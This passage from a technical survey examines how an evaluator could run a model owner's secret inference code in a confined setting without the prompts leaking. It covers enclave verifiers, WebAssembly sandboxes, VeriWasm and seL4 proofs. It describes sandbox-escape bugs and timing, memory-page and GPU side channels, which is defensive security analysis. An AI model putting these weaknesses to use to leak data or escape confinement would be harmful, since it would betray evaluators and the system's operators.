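CHANCEL sends output in fixed amounts at fixed intervals, but it does not fully hide how long a request takes. Ahmad and colleagues also leave channels through the processor's hardware out of scope, so a hostile host could still watch which of the enclave's own pages the program uses. They assume that the owner will not return wrong answers because clients could compare two providers, but an evaluator testing a unique model has no second provider to compare.

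### What happens with a real serving stack

**Code compiled while running.** P4 forbids code compiled while the program runs, and CHANCEL also makes the program's code unwritable. Any Python code can still run safely if the interpreter's writes are guarded, because the interpreter is an ordinary compiled program that reads Python code as data. As with Ryoan, the difficulty is inference software that compiles parts of a model at start-up. The owner could compile these parts in advance and send in the result, but would then have to fix the model's settings early. Alternatively, the verifier could check each new piece of code before it runs, but neither system supports this.

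**Large libraries.** The program and its libraries must all go into one file that contains the checks. According to the project's code repository, *Deflection*, the compiler currently supports C, but much of PyTorch is in C++. Nvidia supplies some of its libraries only in compiled form, so the owner cannot recompile them. A tool that adds checks to compiled programs could help, and the evaluator would not have to trust it. Deflection's enclave also sets aside only 28 MB for the program's code by default, while PyTorch's libraries take up hundreds of megabytes.

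The verifier reads machine code, so it can check hand-written assembly as easily as compiled code. But the compiler inserts its checks while translating C and doesn't add them to separate assembly files, so the verifier would reject those files until somebody added the checks by hand. Some vector instructions are harder to handle because they write to as many as sixteen addresses at once, and the published check examines only one.

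*AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes some of Deflection's designers, eases part of this by moving the difficult analysis and theorem proving outside the enclave. Untrusted software makes assertions about the program, and small validators inside the enclave check them, which is closer to Necula's division of work. AGORA can check that compiled WebAssembly stays in its sandbox, so it is not tied to one special compiler. It can also check a program's defences against a processor flaw that lets an attacker feed false values into an enclave. However, it supports only x86 code.

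### GPU kernels

Deflection's verifier would treat a GPU kernel as data, because the kernel is not CPU code. The GPU also lies outside the SGX enclave, so P1 would block all writes of commands or data to it, and the owner could not launch the kernel. If the designers made an exception for the GPU, the hidden code could send prompts there, and an unchecked kernel could leak them.

Nvidia's confidential mode does not solve this problem. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it also encrypts the links between GPUs, but it doesn't restrict what the owner's GPU kernels do with the data.

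The closest thing to Deflection for GPUs is *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which lets programs whose owners don't trust each other share one GPU. Its validator reads the compiled GPU kernel, so the owner would not have to reveal the source code. The validator works out which memory addresses the kernel can reach and approves the kernel only if all of them are permitted.

One of their examples fills a block of memory with a number. The GPU runs 128 groups of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes:

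address = base + 4 × (256 × group + thread)

Groups run from 0 to 127 and threads from 0 to 255, so the last write starts 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes after the base. The validator calculates this offset once, when the GPU kernel is loaded. At each launch, a trusted monitor only has to confirm that the base leaves enough room. The GPU kernel needs no extra checks, so it runs at full speed, as in Necula's scheme.

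This works well for neural networks because most of their GPU kernels multiply matrices in regular patterns. On an AMD RX 6900 XT, inference with the language model BERT took about 2% longer, and training a small GPT model took no longer. Validating all 73 GPU kernels for the GPT model took 162 milliseconds.

Honeycomb's method fails when an address depends on a value in memory, as when a program looks up a position in a table and then accesses it. The developer has to add a check that runs on each such access, much as in Deflection. The GPT model needed 44 of these checks, which added almost no overhead. vLLM would probably need them too, because it looks up the memory blocks that hold its stored results in a table. Honeycomb also rejects GPU kernels that modify themselves or compute where to jump, though Mai and colleagues found that computed jumps are rare in practice.

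Honeycomb has about 83,000 lines of trusted code, including 12,300 for the validator. Honeycomb replaces the trusted GPU driver, one of the biggest obstacles to running inference on a system like HiStar. But it supports only one consumer graphics card, and Mai and colleagues had to patch the software beneath PyTorch to load the approved GPU kernels, which they found harder than the validation. They also leave timing out of scope, so an approved GPU kernel could still leak data through its running time.

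Honeycomb does not confine the CPU half of the program, and Deflection cannot check the GPU half. A verifier for a whole serving stack would need to cover both halves, and none of these systems does.

Recent work on Nvidia's cards, which most large models use, mainly concerns accidental bugs. *CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, catches invalid memory accesses on ordinary Nvidia GPUs by attaching size limits to blocks of memory. *WarpGuard* (2026) addresses control-flow integrity, the GPU counterpart of P5, for compiled Nvidia programs. A Deflection-style system could build on such checks, but the enclave would still need a verifier to confirm that a hostile owner had not left them out, and Nvidia does not fully document the machine code that the verifier would have to read.

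## Veracruz: running the secret program as WebAssembly

Deflection's verifier searches the owner's machine code for risky instructions and confirms that a check guards each one. Veracruz, a research system from the chip designer Arm, instead requires the owner to deliver the program in WebAssembly, a format with no instruction for reaching outside the sandbox. Browsers have run WebAssembly since 2017, and Google chose it to replace Native Client.

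### How WebAssembly confines a program

A WebAssembly program, or module, consists of instructions for an imaginary processor. The first version of WebAssembly had only 172 instructions. Most work on a stack of temporary values. For example, the addition instruction takes the top two numbers off the stack and puts back their sum. Software called a runtime either carries out the instructions one at a time or compiles them into machine code for the real processor.

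Before a module runs, the runtime validates it by checking that every instruction will receive values of the right type. This is possible because the number and types of the values on the stack at each instruction don't depend on the module's input, as *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (2026) explains. For example, the runtime rejects a module that uses a decimal number as a memory address.

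A module normally keeps its data in one block of memory, and every address it uses is an offset from the start of that block. The module isn't given the block's location in the machine's real memory, and the runtime stops it if it goes past the end. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), by the developers of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's WebAssembly engine, explains that browsers enforce this limit with little overhead by reserving 4 GB of addresses for every module, the full range of a 32-bit offset. As in 64-bit Native Client, an access outside the module's data lands in an unusable zone and fails.

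A module also cannot jump to an address it has computed. Its branches lead only to marked points in the same function. To call a function chosen at run time, it gives an index into a table, and the runtime checks that the entry exists and that the function has the expected type. Return addresses stay in memory that the module cannot reach, according to the *Security* documentation for Wasmtime, the runtime that Veracruz uses. Deflection has to insert checks into the program to get the same effect.

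WebAssembly has no instruction for calling the operating system. A module can affect the outside world only through functions that the runtime provides, and it must list these imports by name. WASI is a standard set of such functions for jobs like reading files and generating random numbers. It controls access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each grant one specific right to one specific object. WASI's *Security* explains that a module under WASI starts with no permissions, whereas a Linux program inherits all of its user's permissions.

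### A module with two functions

Suppose a runtime inside an enclave gives the owner's module only two functions:

- `read_input(offset, length)` copies the next part of the prompts into the module's memory, starting at the offset.
- `write_output(offset, length)` copies part of the module's memory into a file of answers.

If the module also imports a function that opens network connections, the runtime refuses to start it, so the evaluator finds out before sending any prompts. The runtime could show the evaluator the list of imports, because the list is separate from the code and reveals little about how the code works.

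A malicious module can read every prompt, but it cannot open a file, contact another program, look at a clock, read the runtime's encryption keys or create new machine code. The two functions need more care, because they run outside the sandbox. If the module passes `read_input` an offset beyond the end of its memory, a version that doesn't check the offset would overwrite part of the runtime. The function therefore has to check both numbers on every call.

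The module can still vary several things that somebody outside might notice:

| What the module can vary | Who could notice | What would hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the answers | Whoever receives them | Sending them to the evaluator alone |
| The length of the answers and the number of writes | The host, from the size and number of encrypted messages | Collecting all the output in the enclave and padding it to a fixed size |
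| How long it runs | The host | Releasing the output at a fixed time |
| How much memory it uses | The host, if the enclave asks for more | Setting aside the maximum at the start |
| Whether it crashes or never finishes | The host and the evaluator | Sending a file of the same size at the same time anyway |
| Which parts of its memory it touches | A hostile host that tracks memory pages | Nothing in WebAssembly |

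WebAssembly does help with one of Ryoan's weaknesses, that hidden code can leak more when the evaluator repeats a prompt. WebAssembly's *Security*, a page by the format's developers, describes execution as deterministic with limited exceptions. If the runtime gives the module no clock and no random numbers, and starts a fresh copy for each prompt, the module does the same work every time it receives the same prompt, so repeating the prompt reveals nothing new. Rossberg (2025), announcing version 3.0 of the standard, describes a profile that removes the remaining exceptions, such as some results of floating-point arithmetic. But the evaluator loses this protection if it supplies random numbers to get varied answers.

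### Roles, policy file and file rights

Brossard, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Private delegated computations using strong isolation*, designed Veracruz for parties who want to compute something together but don't trust each other. Each party has one or more of four roles:

- A program provider supplies a program.
- A data provider supplies input.
- A result receiver gets the output.
- The delegate owns the machine.

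One example in the Veracruz paper is a company that charges customers for each use of a secret algorithm. The company is the program provider, and the customer is both data provider and result receiver. The company never sees the customer's data or results, and the customer never sees the algorithm. An evaluation works the same way, except that the model owner also supplies weights.

A public policy file sets the terms. It lists the parties, their roles, the hash of the Veracruz runtime and the hash of each program. It also gives each party rights to particular files. These files exist only in the enclave's memory and disappear when the enclave closes. For an evaluation on a third party's machine, the rights could look like this:

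| Party | Roles | File rights |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Data provider, result receiver | Write the prompts, read the answers |
| Model owner | Program provider, data provider | Write the program and the weights |
| The owner's program | | Read the prompts and weights, write the answers |
| Cloud company | Delegate | None |

A run would then go as follows:

1. The cloud company starts an enclave that holds the Veracruz runtime, which is open source.
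2. The evaluator and the owner each open an encrypted connection and check that the enclave holds the runtime named in the policy file.
3. The owner uploads the program and the weights.
4. The evaluator asks the runtime for the hash of the loaded program, compares it with the policy file and uploads the prompts.
5. The evaluator requests the result, which starts the program.
6. The program writes its answers to the agreed file, and the runtime sends them to the evaluator.

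In a later version of the paper, Brossard, Bryant and colleagues say they know of no practical, general way to limit what a hidden program does, so the other parties have to trust its hash blindly. That conclusion is too pessimistic for an evaluation, because only the evaluator receives the answers and the file rights stop the program from sending the prompts to anyone else.

However, the warning applies to any score that the owner receives, and to the size and timing of messages. Ryoan pads its messages, but Brossard and colleagues don't describe Veracruz doing so. They hope to offer a way to prove that a program's running time doesn't depend on its data, but expect the restrictions to be too severe for general-purpose software. They also plan to let owners disclose chosen properties of a secret program, which Veracruz would then enforce.

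The server that checks attestations is another weak point. It examines each new enclave and issues a certificate, so that the parties don't have to deal with every chip maker's format. The server does not run in an enclave, and everyone has to trust whoever runs it. A model owner who ran it could certify a fake enclave, so the evaluator should run the server or choose who does.

Other projects, such as Enarx and TWINE, also run WebAssembly inside enclaves. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes this combination as a two-way sandbox, because the enclave protects the program from the machine and the runtime protects the machine from the program. An evaluator relies on the runtime to protect the prompts from the program as well.

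### The deep-learning and video case studies

Brossard and colleagues tested Veracruz on neural networks built with Darknet, a small open-source library. On a desktop computer, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and ran a trained network on one image. They also combined three small models, as organisations might do after training separately. Combining them took less than a millisecond.

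In the video study, a camera maker wants to offer customers a service that detects objects in their videos, and to assure them that the company cannot watch the footage. The customer's camera stores encrypted video in Amazon's cloud. The customer checks the policy file and the enclave's attestation, then sends the decryption key straight to the enclave. The program inside decodes the video and runs YOLOv3, an object-detection model, on each of its 240 frames.

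| Task | Ordinary compiled program | WebAssembly in Veracruz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the digit network on 10,000 images | 8.0 s | 17.1 s | 2.1 |
| Run a trained network on one image | 0.61 s | 2.51 s | 4.1 |
| Detect objects in the video, Amazon server | 1,591 s | 2,317 s in an enclave | 1.5 |
| Detect objects with a smaller model, Raspberry Pi 4 | 773 s | 880 s under IceCap | 1.1 |

IceCap is the team's software substitute for an enclave, built on the seL4 kernel. The neural-network programs took almost exactly as long in Wasmtime alone as in Veracruz, so WebAssembly caused nearly all the slowdown. On the Amazon server, WebAssembly added about 39% to the running time and the enclave about another 5%. Brossard and colleagues found that the program spent most of its time multiplying matrices, which an ordinary compiler can optimise better.

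Starting the enclave, checking it and loading the program took about four seconds, while uploading the model and the video took 282 seconds. For a large language model, loading the weights would probably also be the slowest part of the set-up.

Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would avoid the need for an enclave, but it is far slower than Veracruz. In the largest test, multiplying two matrices took 0.12 seconds in Veracruz and more than ten minutes with fully homomorphic encryption.

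### The compiler has to be right

The evaluator's main objection is that confinement depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. The compiler inserts safety checks, then makes the code faster, sometimes by moving a check out of a loop so that it runs only once, or by removing a check that an earlier one already covers. If it does this incorrectly, a carefully written module can reach outside its memory. In Veracruz, the module shares an enclave with the runtime, which has the encryption keys and a route to the network, so a module that escaped could send out every prompt.

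Johnson, Thien and colleagues describe one such bug in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). In a compiler called Lucet, a step that moved code out of loops let malicious modules read memory they should not have been able to reach.

In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed a similar bug in Cranelift, its main compiler. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34971*, the compiled code could compute the same address in two different ways, then check one result and use the other. A module could therefore pass the check and still read or write anything in the surrounding program's memory. But few users were at risk. According to Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the Julia programming language project, the bug affected only modules with 64-bit memory on ARM processors, and only if someone had turned off the default protection against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit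 how processors predict what a program will do next.

### VeriWasm: checking the compiled code

An evaluator can avoid trusting the compiler by checking what it produces. Johnson and colleagues presented a tool for this, VeriWasm, in 2021. It reads the finished machine code in four steps:

1. It turns the bytes back into instructions and maps every path through each function.
2. It rejects any instruction that Lucet would not normally produce, such as a call to the operating system.
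3. It follows each path and records which registers hold the start of the module's memory and which hold a number below 2³².
4. It approves an access to the module's memory only if the address is the start plus at most two numbers below 2³².

Since 2³² bytes is 4 GB, such an address always lies less than 8 GB after the start:

address = start + a + b < start + 8 GB

Lucet reserves 8 GB for each module and makes the upper half unusable, so an approved access either stays in the module's memory or fails. For example, VeriWasm approves a read from start + x + 72 if the code has just truncated x to 32 bits, and rejects it if x could be larger.

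VeriWasm applies similar rules to the program's stack, its global variables and its jumps. It restricts reads as well as writes, so a module cannot signal to the host by reading ordinary memory. Deflection's policies allow such signalling. VeriWasm needs a more complicated checker than Native Client's because a WebAssembly compiler may move or remove checks, whereas Native Client keeps each check next to the instruction it protects.

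VeriWasm caught all eleven known bugs from Lucet and older sandboxes that Johnson and colleagues tested it on. It also approved all 119 ordinary modules they tried, including 103 used by customers of the network company Fastly. The median check took 1.7 seconds, although one module took three minutes. Inference software is much larger than most of these modules, but an enclave would need to check it only once per version.

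They also used the proof assistant Coq to prove that VeriWasm's method never approves an unsafe program. While writing the proof, they found that their early version lacked four checks. For example, it assumed that a function would restore certain registers before returning, which a malicious function might not do.

The proof covers a simplified 19-instruction language that stands in for real machine code. An evaluator still has to trust the disassembler that reads the real code, as with Deflection. VeriWasm also doesn't check the runtime, so it would miss a mistake in a function like `read_input`. Sotoudeh and Yedidia cite a 2023 project, WaVe, that aimed to build a WebAssembly runtime with verified security. VeriWasm originally worked only with Lucet on Intel-type processors, but Brossard and colleagues adapted it to Wasmtime and added support for ARM.

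### Runtime security in 2026

The Cranelift bug was one of many that Wasmtime's developers fixed that month. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists 12 flaws, three times as many as the project had reported in all of 2025. The developers found 11 of them in a three-week search with language models. Two of these were critical and could let a module escape the sandbox. One was the Cranelift bug, and the other was in Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime also offers. Three of the less serious flaws involved passing text between modules, the kind of work `read_input` does.

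Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on Intel-type processors, the most widely used and most closely examined combination. But *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on software for checking attestations, lists two earlier bugs in that combination that could have let a module escape, one from 2021 and one from 2023.

Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions, but nobody had updated their mathematical model since a newer release of Wasmtime introduced the bug. When the developers updated the model, the verification found the same bug. They now plan to run the verification on every change to these rules. An evaluator who relies on a verified compiler should ask which version the proof covers. A tool like VeriWasm has less of this problem because it examines the code that will run.

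Proofs about whole programs are also becoming easier to produce. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a built-in compiler, and a proof that the engine's finished executable never crashes, whatever program a user gives it. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. The proof also covers the machine code that the engine generates while running, and it doesn't depend on trusting the C compiler.

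Someone could probably do the same for a WebAssembly runtime, but an evaluator would need a stronger theorem. Ebner's theorem rules out crashes and access to forbidden memory pages. It doesn't by itself rule out reading the wrong data, possibly including another party's prompts, from a page the program is allowed to use.

### WebAssembly can expose the owner's code

The model owner objects instead that the machine's operator may be able to work out what the secret code does. Puddu, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested this on Intel's SGX in *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments*. They assumed that the operator cannot read the enclave's memory but can observe details of each processor instruction from outside, such as roughly how long it takes and whether it reads or writes memory.

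Researchers ran the same program in two enclaves. One ran it as WebAssembly using WAMR, a small open-source runtime, and the other ran machine code they had compiled from the same WebAssembly beforehand. For each instruction, the researchers counted how many kinds of instruction would have looked the same from outside. If only one kind fits, the operator has identified the instruction.

Machine code instructions were hard to identify. About 80% of the processor's instruction types looked the same as more than 100 others. Even a hypothetical attacker with far better measurements than anyone has today could identify at most 10% of them.

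WebAssembly did much worse. From a single run of each of three test programs, Puddu and colleagues recovered 46% to 50% of the instructions exactly:

| Test program | Instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic functions written in C | 46% |
| Chess engine written in Rust | 49% |
| Hash function written in Rust | 50% |

They narrowed at least 65% of the instructions in each program down to three possibilities or fewer.

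WebAssembly has far fewer instructions than an Intel processor, so the operator has fewer possibilities to consider when identifying each one. The runtime also carries out many processor instructions for each WebAssembly instruction, which gives the operator a longer pattern to recognise. In a simple loop that multiplied numbers, loading and running the WebAssembly took 123 times as many processor instructions as the compiled version.

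Most of the leak happened while the runtime was loading the module, when it reads every instruction, including those the program never uses. The operator can also compare the pattern with known software. Puddu and colleagues recognised ten small functions in a large public library this way, so an operator might learn which libraries an owner uses.

The attack reveals the program's instructions but not the constants in them or the model's weights, which the program reads as data. It threatens the secrecy of the owner's methods, such as how the server schedules requests or computes attention. A competitor would still have to reconstruct those methods from an incomplete list of instructions.

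Newer enclaves don't solve the problem. In *Lost in the Pages*, Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025) attacked the same runtime in an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine and recovered more than 70% of the code in most cases. They measured accuracy differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Neither team attacked Wasmtime, but Puddu and colleagues inspected its source and found a similar loading process. They reported their results to the Veracruz team, which replied that side channels were outside its threat model but that it would explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

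If the code's owner hosts the machine, the host already knows the code. The code is at risk of leaking to the host when the evaluator or a cloud company hosts the machine, but those arrangements protect the prompts best.

The owner could instead compile the WebAssembly themselves and send the machine code, which Puddu and colleagues found much harder to read from outside the enclave. The evaluator would then need a tool like VeriWasm inside the enclave to check that the code stays in its sandbox. But such a tool also reads the code one instruction at a time and does different work for each kind of instruction, so the check might leak the code in the same way that loading WebAssembly does. The same concern applies to Deflection's verifier.

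One way around this is for the owner to run the public checker on its own machine, in an enclave that would sign the hash of any code that passed. The enclave that receives the prompts, on somebody else's machine, would accept only code whose hash the owner's enclave had signed. This would work as long as the owner could not make its own enclave sign a false result.

### Fitting a large model into WebAssembly

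Until recently, a module's memory could hold at most 4 GB, which is too little for most language models. Version 3.0 of the standard, which Rossberg announced in September 2025, allows 64-bit addresses, raising the theoretical limit to 16 exabytes. Browsers limit a module to 16 GB, but a server runtime doesn't have to.

The larger memory makes programs slower because a runtime cannot reserve all the addresses that a 64-bit offset might reach. According to the SpiderMonkey developers, every access therefore needs a bounds check. To produce one token, a typical model with seven billion parameters reads all 14 GB of its weights. At 16 bytes per read, that is 875 million reads, each with a check unless the compiler can show that one check covers several of them. Version 3.0 also lets one module use several memories. An owner could split the weights across four 32-bit memories and keep the faster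 method, but would have to rewrite the code that reads them.

WebAssembly also makes less use of the processor, because its vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, handle 128 bits at a time, while many server processors can handle 512. Cranelift performs only basic optimisations compared with LLVM, according to *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026).

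Rossberg doesn't list threads among the features of WebAssembly 3.0, although some runtimes support them as an extension. Without threads, a module can use only one processor core at a time, whereas inference software normally spreads a matrix multiplication over many. Threads would also let a module measure time without a clock from the runtime, because one thread could count while another worked. The order in which threads finish can vary between runs, so the same prompt might no longer lead to the same work each time.

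The slowdown varies a lot between programs. Brossard and colleagues measured an average of 13% on a set of small numerical programs, compared with the fourfold slowdown for running a trained network on one image. More recently, *TrustMee* reports that a module for checking AMD attestations took 3.67 times as long as ordinary code, mostly because its encryption software was written for real processors.

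To recover some of the speed, Veracruz lets developers add "native modules" to the runtime, which are ordinary compiled functions that a WebAssembly program can call by reading and writing special files. A module that converts data between formats cut a test job from 375 seconds to 238. An inference server could likewise run the owner's secret code in WebAssembly and use a public native module for matrix multiplication. This resembles Chiron, which runs secret code in a sandbox and a public machine-learning library outside it.

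Each native module runs outside the sandbox, so the evaluator has to trust it as much as it trusts the runtime. A native module therefore can't be secret, and an owner whose secret is a fast attention routine would have to publish it or accept the slower WebAssembly version. Brossard and colleagues estimate that native modules for neural networks would have saved at most about 38% in the video study. A GPU would give a much larger speed-up, but Veracruz doesn't support one. Secret GPU kernels also need their own sandbox, a problem that a later system, Continuum, addresses.

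## seL4: a kernel with a proof against leaks

In Veracruz, one compiler bug could let the owner's secret module escape its sandbox. An operating-system kernel can isolate programs more strongly by giving each one its own region of memory. The processor blocks any attempt to reach outside that region, whichever compiler the program's author used. The evaluator then has to trust the kernel, and an ordinary kernel is hard to trust. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year.

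seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough for its creators to prove mathematically that the code does what its specification says. Later proofs show that it can stop one program from learning another's secrets. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran on it, and nobody succeeded.

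### What a capability allows

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the jobs that need full control of the processor. It separates programs' memory, shares out processor time and passes messages. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. On Linux, a GPU driver usually runs inside the kernel, so anyone who takes over the driver controls the whole machine. On seL4, the attacker gets only what the driver itself may touch.

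Capabilities, the kind of token that WASI uses for files, determine what a program can do in seL4. One capability might let a program read a page of memory, and another might let it send on a channel. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, and programs refer to them by number. A program that holds no capability for an object cannot even ask for it.

A program can copy a capability, giving the copy the same or fewer rights, and can pass the copy on if it has a channel that permits this. It can also revoke a capability, which cancels every copy made from it.

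When the machine starts, the kernel gives the capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which divides the memory among the others. The kernel keeps no shared pool. To create a thread, a program has to give up some of its own memory to hold the kernel's records. This design closes a storage channel of the kind Lampson described. In an ordinary kernel, a confined program could signal to an accomplice by using up a shared pool, which would make the accomplice's requests for memory fail.

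In seL4, whoever sets up the machine decides which programs share memory or channels, and the kernel enforces those decisions. Unlike HiStar, where labels follow data from program to program and the kernel checks each flow as it happens, seL4 doesn't track which data is secret.

### Four components and their capabilities

Suppose an evaluation runs as four programs on seL4. They exchange data through five buffers, each an area of memory that two programs share. Each program also has capabilities for its own private memory.

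| Component | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Evaluator's harness | Read the incoming buffer; write the prompt buffer; read the answer buffer; write the outgoing buffer |
| Owner's server | Read the prompt buffer; write the answer buffer; read and write the GPU buffer |
| GPU driver | Read and write the GPU buffer; use the GPU's control registers |
| Network driver | Write the incoming buffer; read the outgoing buffer; use the network card's control registers |

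The evaluator's encrypted prompts arrive through the network driver. The harness decrypts them and copies them into the prompt buffer. The server computes the answers using the GPU, and the harness encrypts them and puts them in the outgoing buffer.

The check that the server cannot reach the network driver on its own starts with the server and adds every component that shares something with it, leaving out the harness. The server shares the GPU buffer with the GPU driver, so the GPU driver joins the group. The GPU driver shares nothing with any other component, so the group is complete. Neither the server nor the GPU driver holds a capability to the incoming buffer, the outgoing buffer or the network card. Every route from the server to the network therefore passes through the harness, which the evaluator wrote.

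The evaluator also needs to know that the server and the GPU driver cannot obtain more capabilities later. There are three ways they might try:

1. They can copy a capability they already have, but the copy refers to the same object.
2. They can turn some of their memory into new kernel objects, but only memory they already hold.
3. They can receive a capability from another program, but only over a channel that permits it. The buffers they share with the harness carry plain data. Writing the number of a capability into a buffer does nothing, because the capability itself stays in the kernel's memory.

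So the set of objects that these two components can reach never grows, whatever the secret code does. The evaluator can confirm this from a table with 12 entries, without reading any of the server's code.

The server still has to receive the weights. During start-up, the first program could give it a temporary capability for a network buffer and revoke that capability before any prompts arrive. This resembles Ryoan's initialisation stage.

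The GPU is a more serious complication because it can read and write main memory without going through the processor. If it can reach the outgoing buffer, the server can use it to copy prompts there, and the table of capabilities won't prevent the leak. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, has to restrict the GPU to the GPU buffer and the driver's own memory. It must also stop the GPU from sending data straight to the network card, which some server GPUs can do.

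### From the specification to the machine code

Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the first proof, of functional correctness, in July 2009. They wrote a precise specification of what each kernel call does. They then proved, in a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

This means the kernel cannot crash, run past the end of an array or let an attacker divert it to other code. According to Heiser, the proof of its 8,500 lines of C is 200,000 lines long.

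Functional correctness alone doesn't make the kernel secure, because a specification could allow any program to read everything. The team therefore proved properties of the specification. One is integrity, which means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow, so the server in the example cannot alter the harness. Toby Murray and colleagues added a proof of confidentiality in 2013.

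Confidentiality was harder to carry over from the specification to the C code. If the specification requires only that a call return some number, code that returns a piece of another program's secret would satisfy it and pass the correctness proof. Murray and colleagues first had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification, so that the code could not satisfy it with a result that depended on a secret.

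A separate tool proves that the compiled kernel means the same as the C code in the proof, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* also lists a proof about initialisation, which connects the capabilities programs hold after start-up with a written list like the table above.

### The noninterference theorem

The confidentiality proof establishes a version of noninterference. Let s and t be two possible states of the whole machine. Write s ≈P t if component P cannot tell them apart, because its memory, its registers and the kernel objects it can read are the same in both. Let run(n, s) be the state that s becomes after n steps. Finally, let sources(n, s, P) be the set of components from which information could reach P during those steps, including P itself. In simplified form, the theorem is:

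If s ≈scheduler t, and s ≈Q t for every Q in sources(n, s, P), then run(n, s) ≈P run(n, t).

In words, if two starting states differ only in places from which no permitted flow reaches P, then P observes the same thing from both.

The order in which components run matters. Suppose the server runs, then the GPU driver, then the network driver. The policy allows no flow from the server or the GPU driver to the network driver, so neither counts as a source for it. If we replaced every prompt in the server's memory with a different one, the network driver would end up in exactly the same state.

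If the harness runs between the server and the network driver, it can read the server's answer and write a packet that depends on it. That makes the server a source, so under the exception for authorised releases, the theorem guarantees nothing about the packet's contents. The evaluator therefore has to check that the harness sends only encrypted answers, padded to a fixed length, at fixed times.

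The theorem is also coarser than the capability table. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that the original proofs use "all or nothing" policies. If a policy allows any information to flow from the harness to the network driver, it allows the driver to learn everything in the harness's memory, including the decrypted prompts. The driver's capabilities still let it read only the outgoing buffer, but the information-flow theorem adds no further limit on what it may learn from the harness.

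### What the theorem assumes

Several of the theorem's assumptions conflict with how an inference server normally runs:

1. The hardware follows its specification. Heiser's examples of what can go wrong include Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory by reading neighbouring rows again and again.
2. The parts of the kernel outside the proof are correct. They include the code that starts the machine, a small amount of assembly code, and the code that saves and restores registers when the processor switches between programs.
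3. The schedule is fixed. Each component gets the same time slots whatever the others do. Otherwise the server could signal by giving up its turn early, so that the network driver ran sooner. With a fixed schedule, slots go to waste whenever a component has nothing to do.
4. The timer is the only source of interrupts, the signals by which a device demands the processor's attention. If the GPU could interrupt at any moment, the server could arrange for the interruption to fall in the network driver's slot. Drivers must instead check their devices at intervals, which ordinary GPU drivers aren't written to do.
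5. No device reads or writes memory on its own. Every GPU used for inference does this constantly.
6. The machine uses one processor core. According to Heiser, work on proofs for several cores is still in progress.
7. Programs learn only what is in the mathematical model of the machine, which covers memory and registers but not time. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel and leaves out timing channels.

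The second assumption has failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw on Arm processors in which the kernel didn't properly save a register called PAR_EL1 when switching between programs, so a value written by one virtual machine's operating system could turn up in another's. The flaw had been present on 64-bit Arm since version 9, and it affected configurations with completed proofs because the proofs assume that switching is correct. The Foundation rated it medium severity and treated it mainly as a way to corrupt data, but it also allowed the kind of leak that the confidentiality theorem is meant to exclude.

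### Which machines the proofs cover

Each proof applies to particular kernel settings on a particular type of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Do the security proofs cover virtual machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | No |
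| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved; confidentiality in 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Proved, except for a faster route for messages | Not proved | No |

Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Barry (2026), who works there, explained at the seL4 Summit that the proof needed new techniques because earlier proofs dealt with objects that stay in memory. A virtual machine's processor state goes into physical registers and may still be there after the kernel switches to another program.

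The last row matters most for an evaluator because Intel's TDX, which the 2026 Gemini tests used, and AMD's SEV-SNP exist only on x86 processors. On x86, the proof shows that the kernel follows its specification but does not establish the noninterference theorem.

Even the correctness proof does not cover the kernel when it runs a virtual machine on x86. The 2026 release also fixed a critical flaw in this setup, which had been in the kernel since version 13. A malicious guest, the system inside the virtual machine, could take over the kernel with help from the virtual machine monitor, the program outside that manages the guest, though neither could do it alone. A model owner allowed to supply both could have carried out the attack, so the monitor should come from the evaluator or a public source.

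seL4 can use an IOMMU, but no proof covers the IOMMU or the kernel code that sets it up, on any processor. This is probably the most important gap for an evaluation, since the IOMMU stops the GPU from accessing the network buffers.

### IceCap: an enclave made of software

Computers without enclave hardware can use seL4 to get some of the same protection. Brossard and colleagues, who built Veracruz, used seL4 to build IceCap for Arm processors. IceCap lets a machine's operator run Linux as usual alongside other people's virtual machines, called isolates, which the operator cannot access.

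In most cloud systems, the operator's software controls the virtual machines and can read their memory. IceCap moves the operator into a virtual machine of its own with limited rights, known as the host. The host decides when each isolate runs and how much memory it gets, but it holds no capability for that memory. Starting an isolate works like this:

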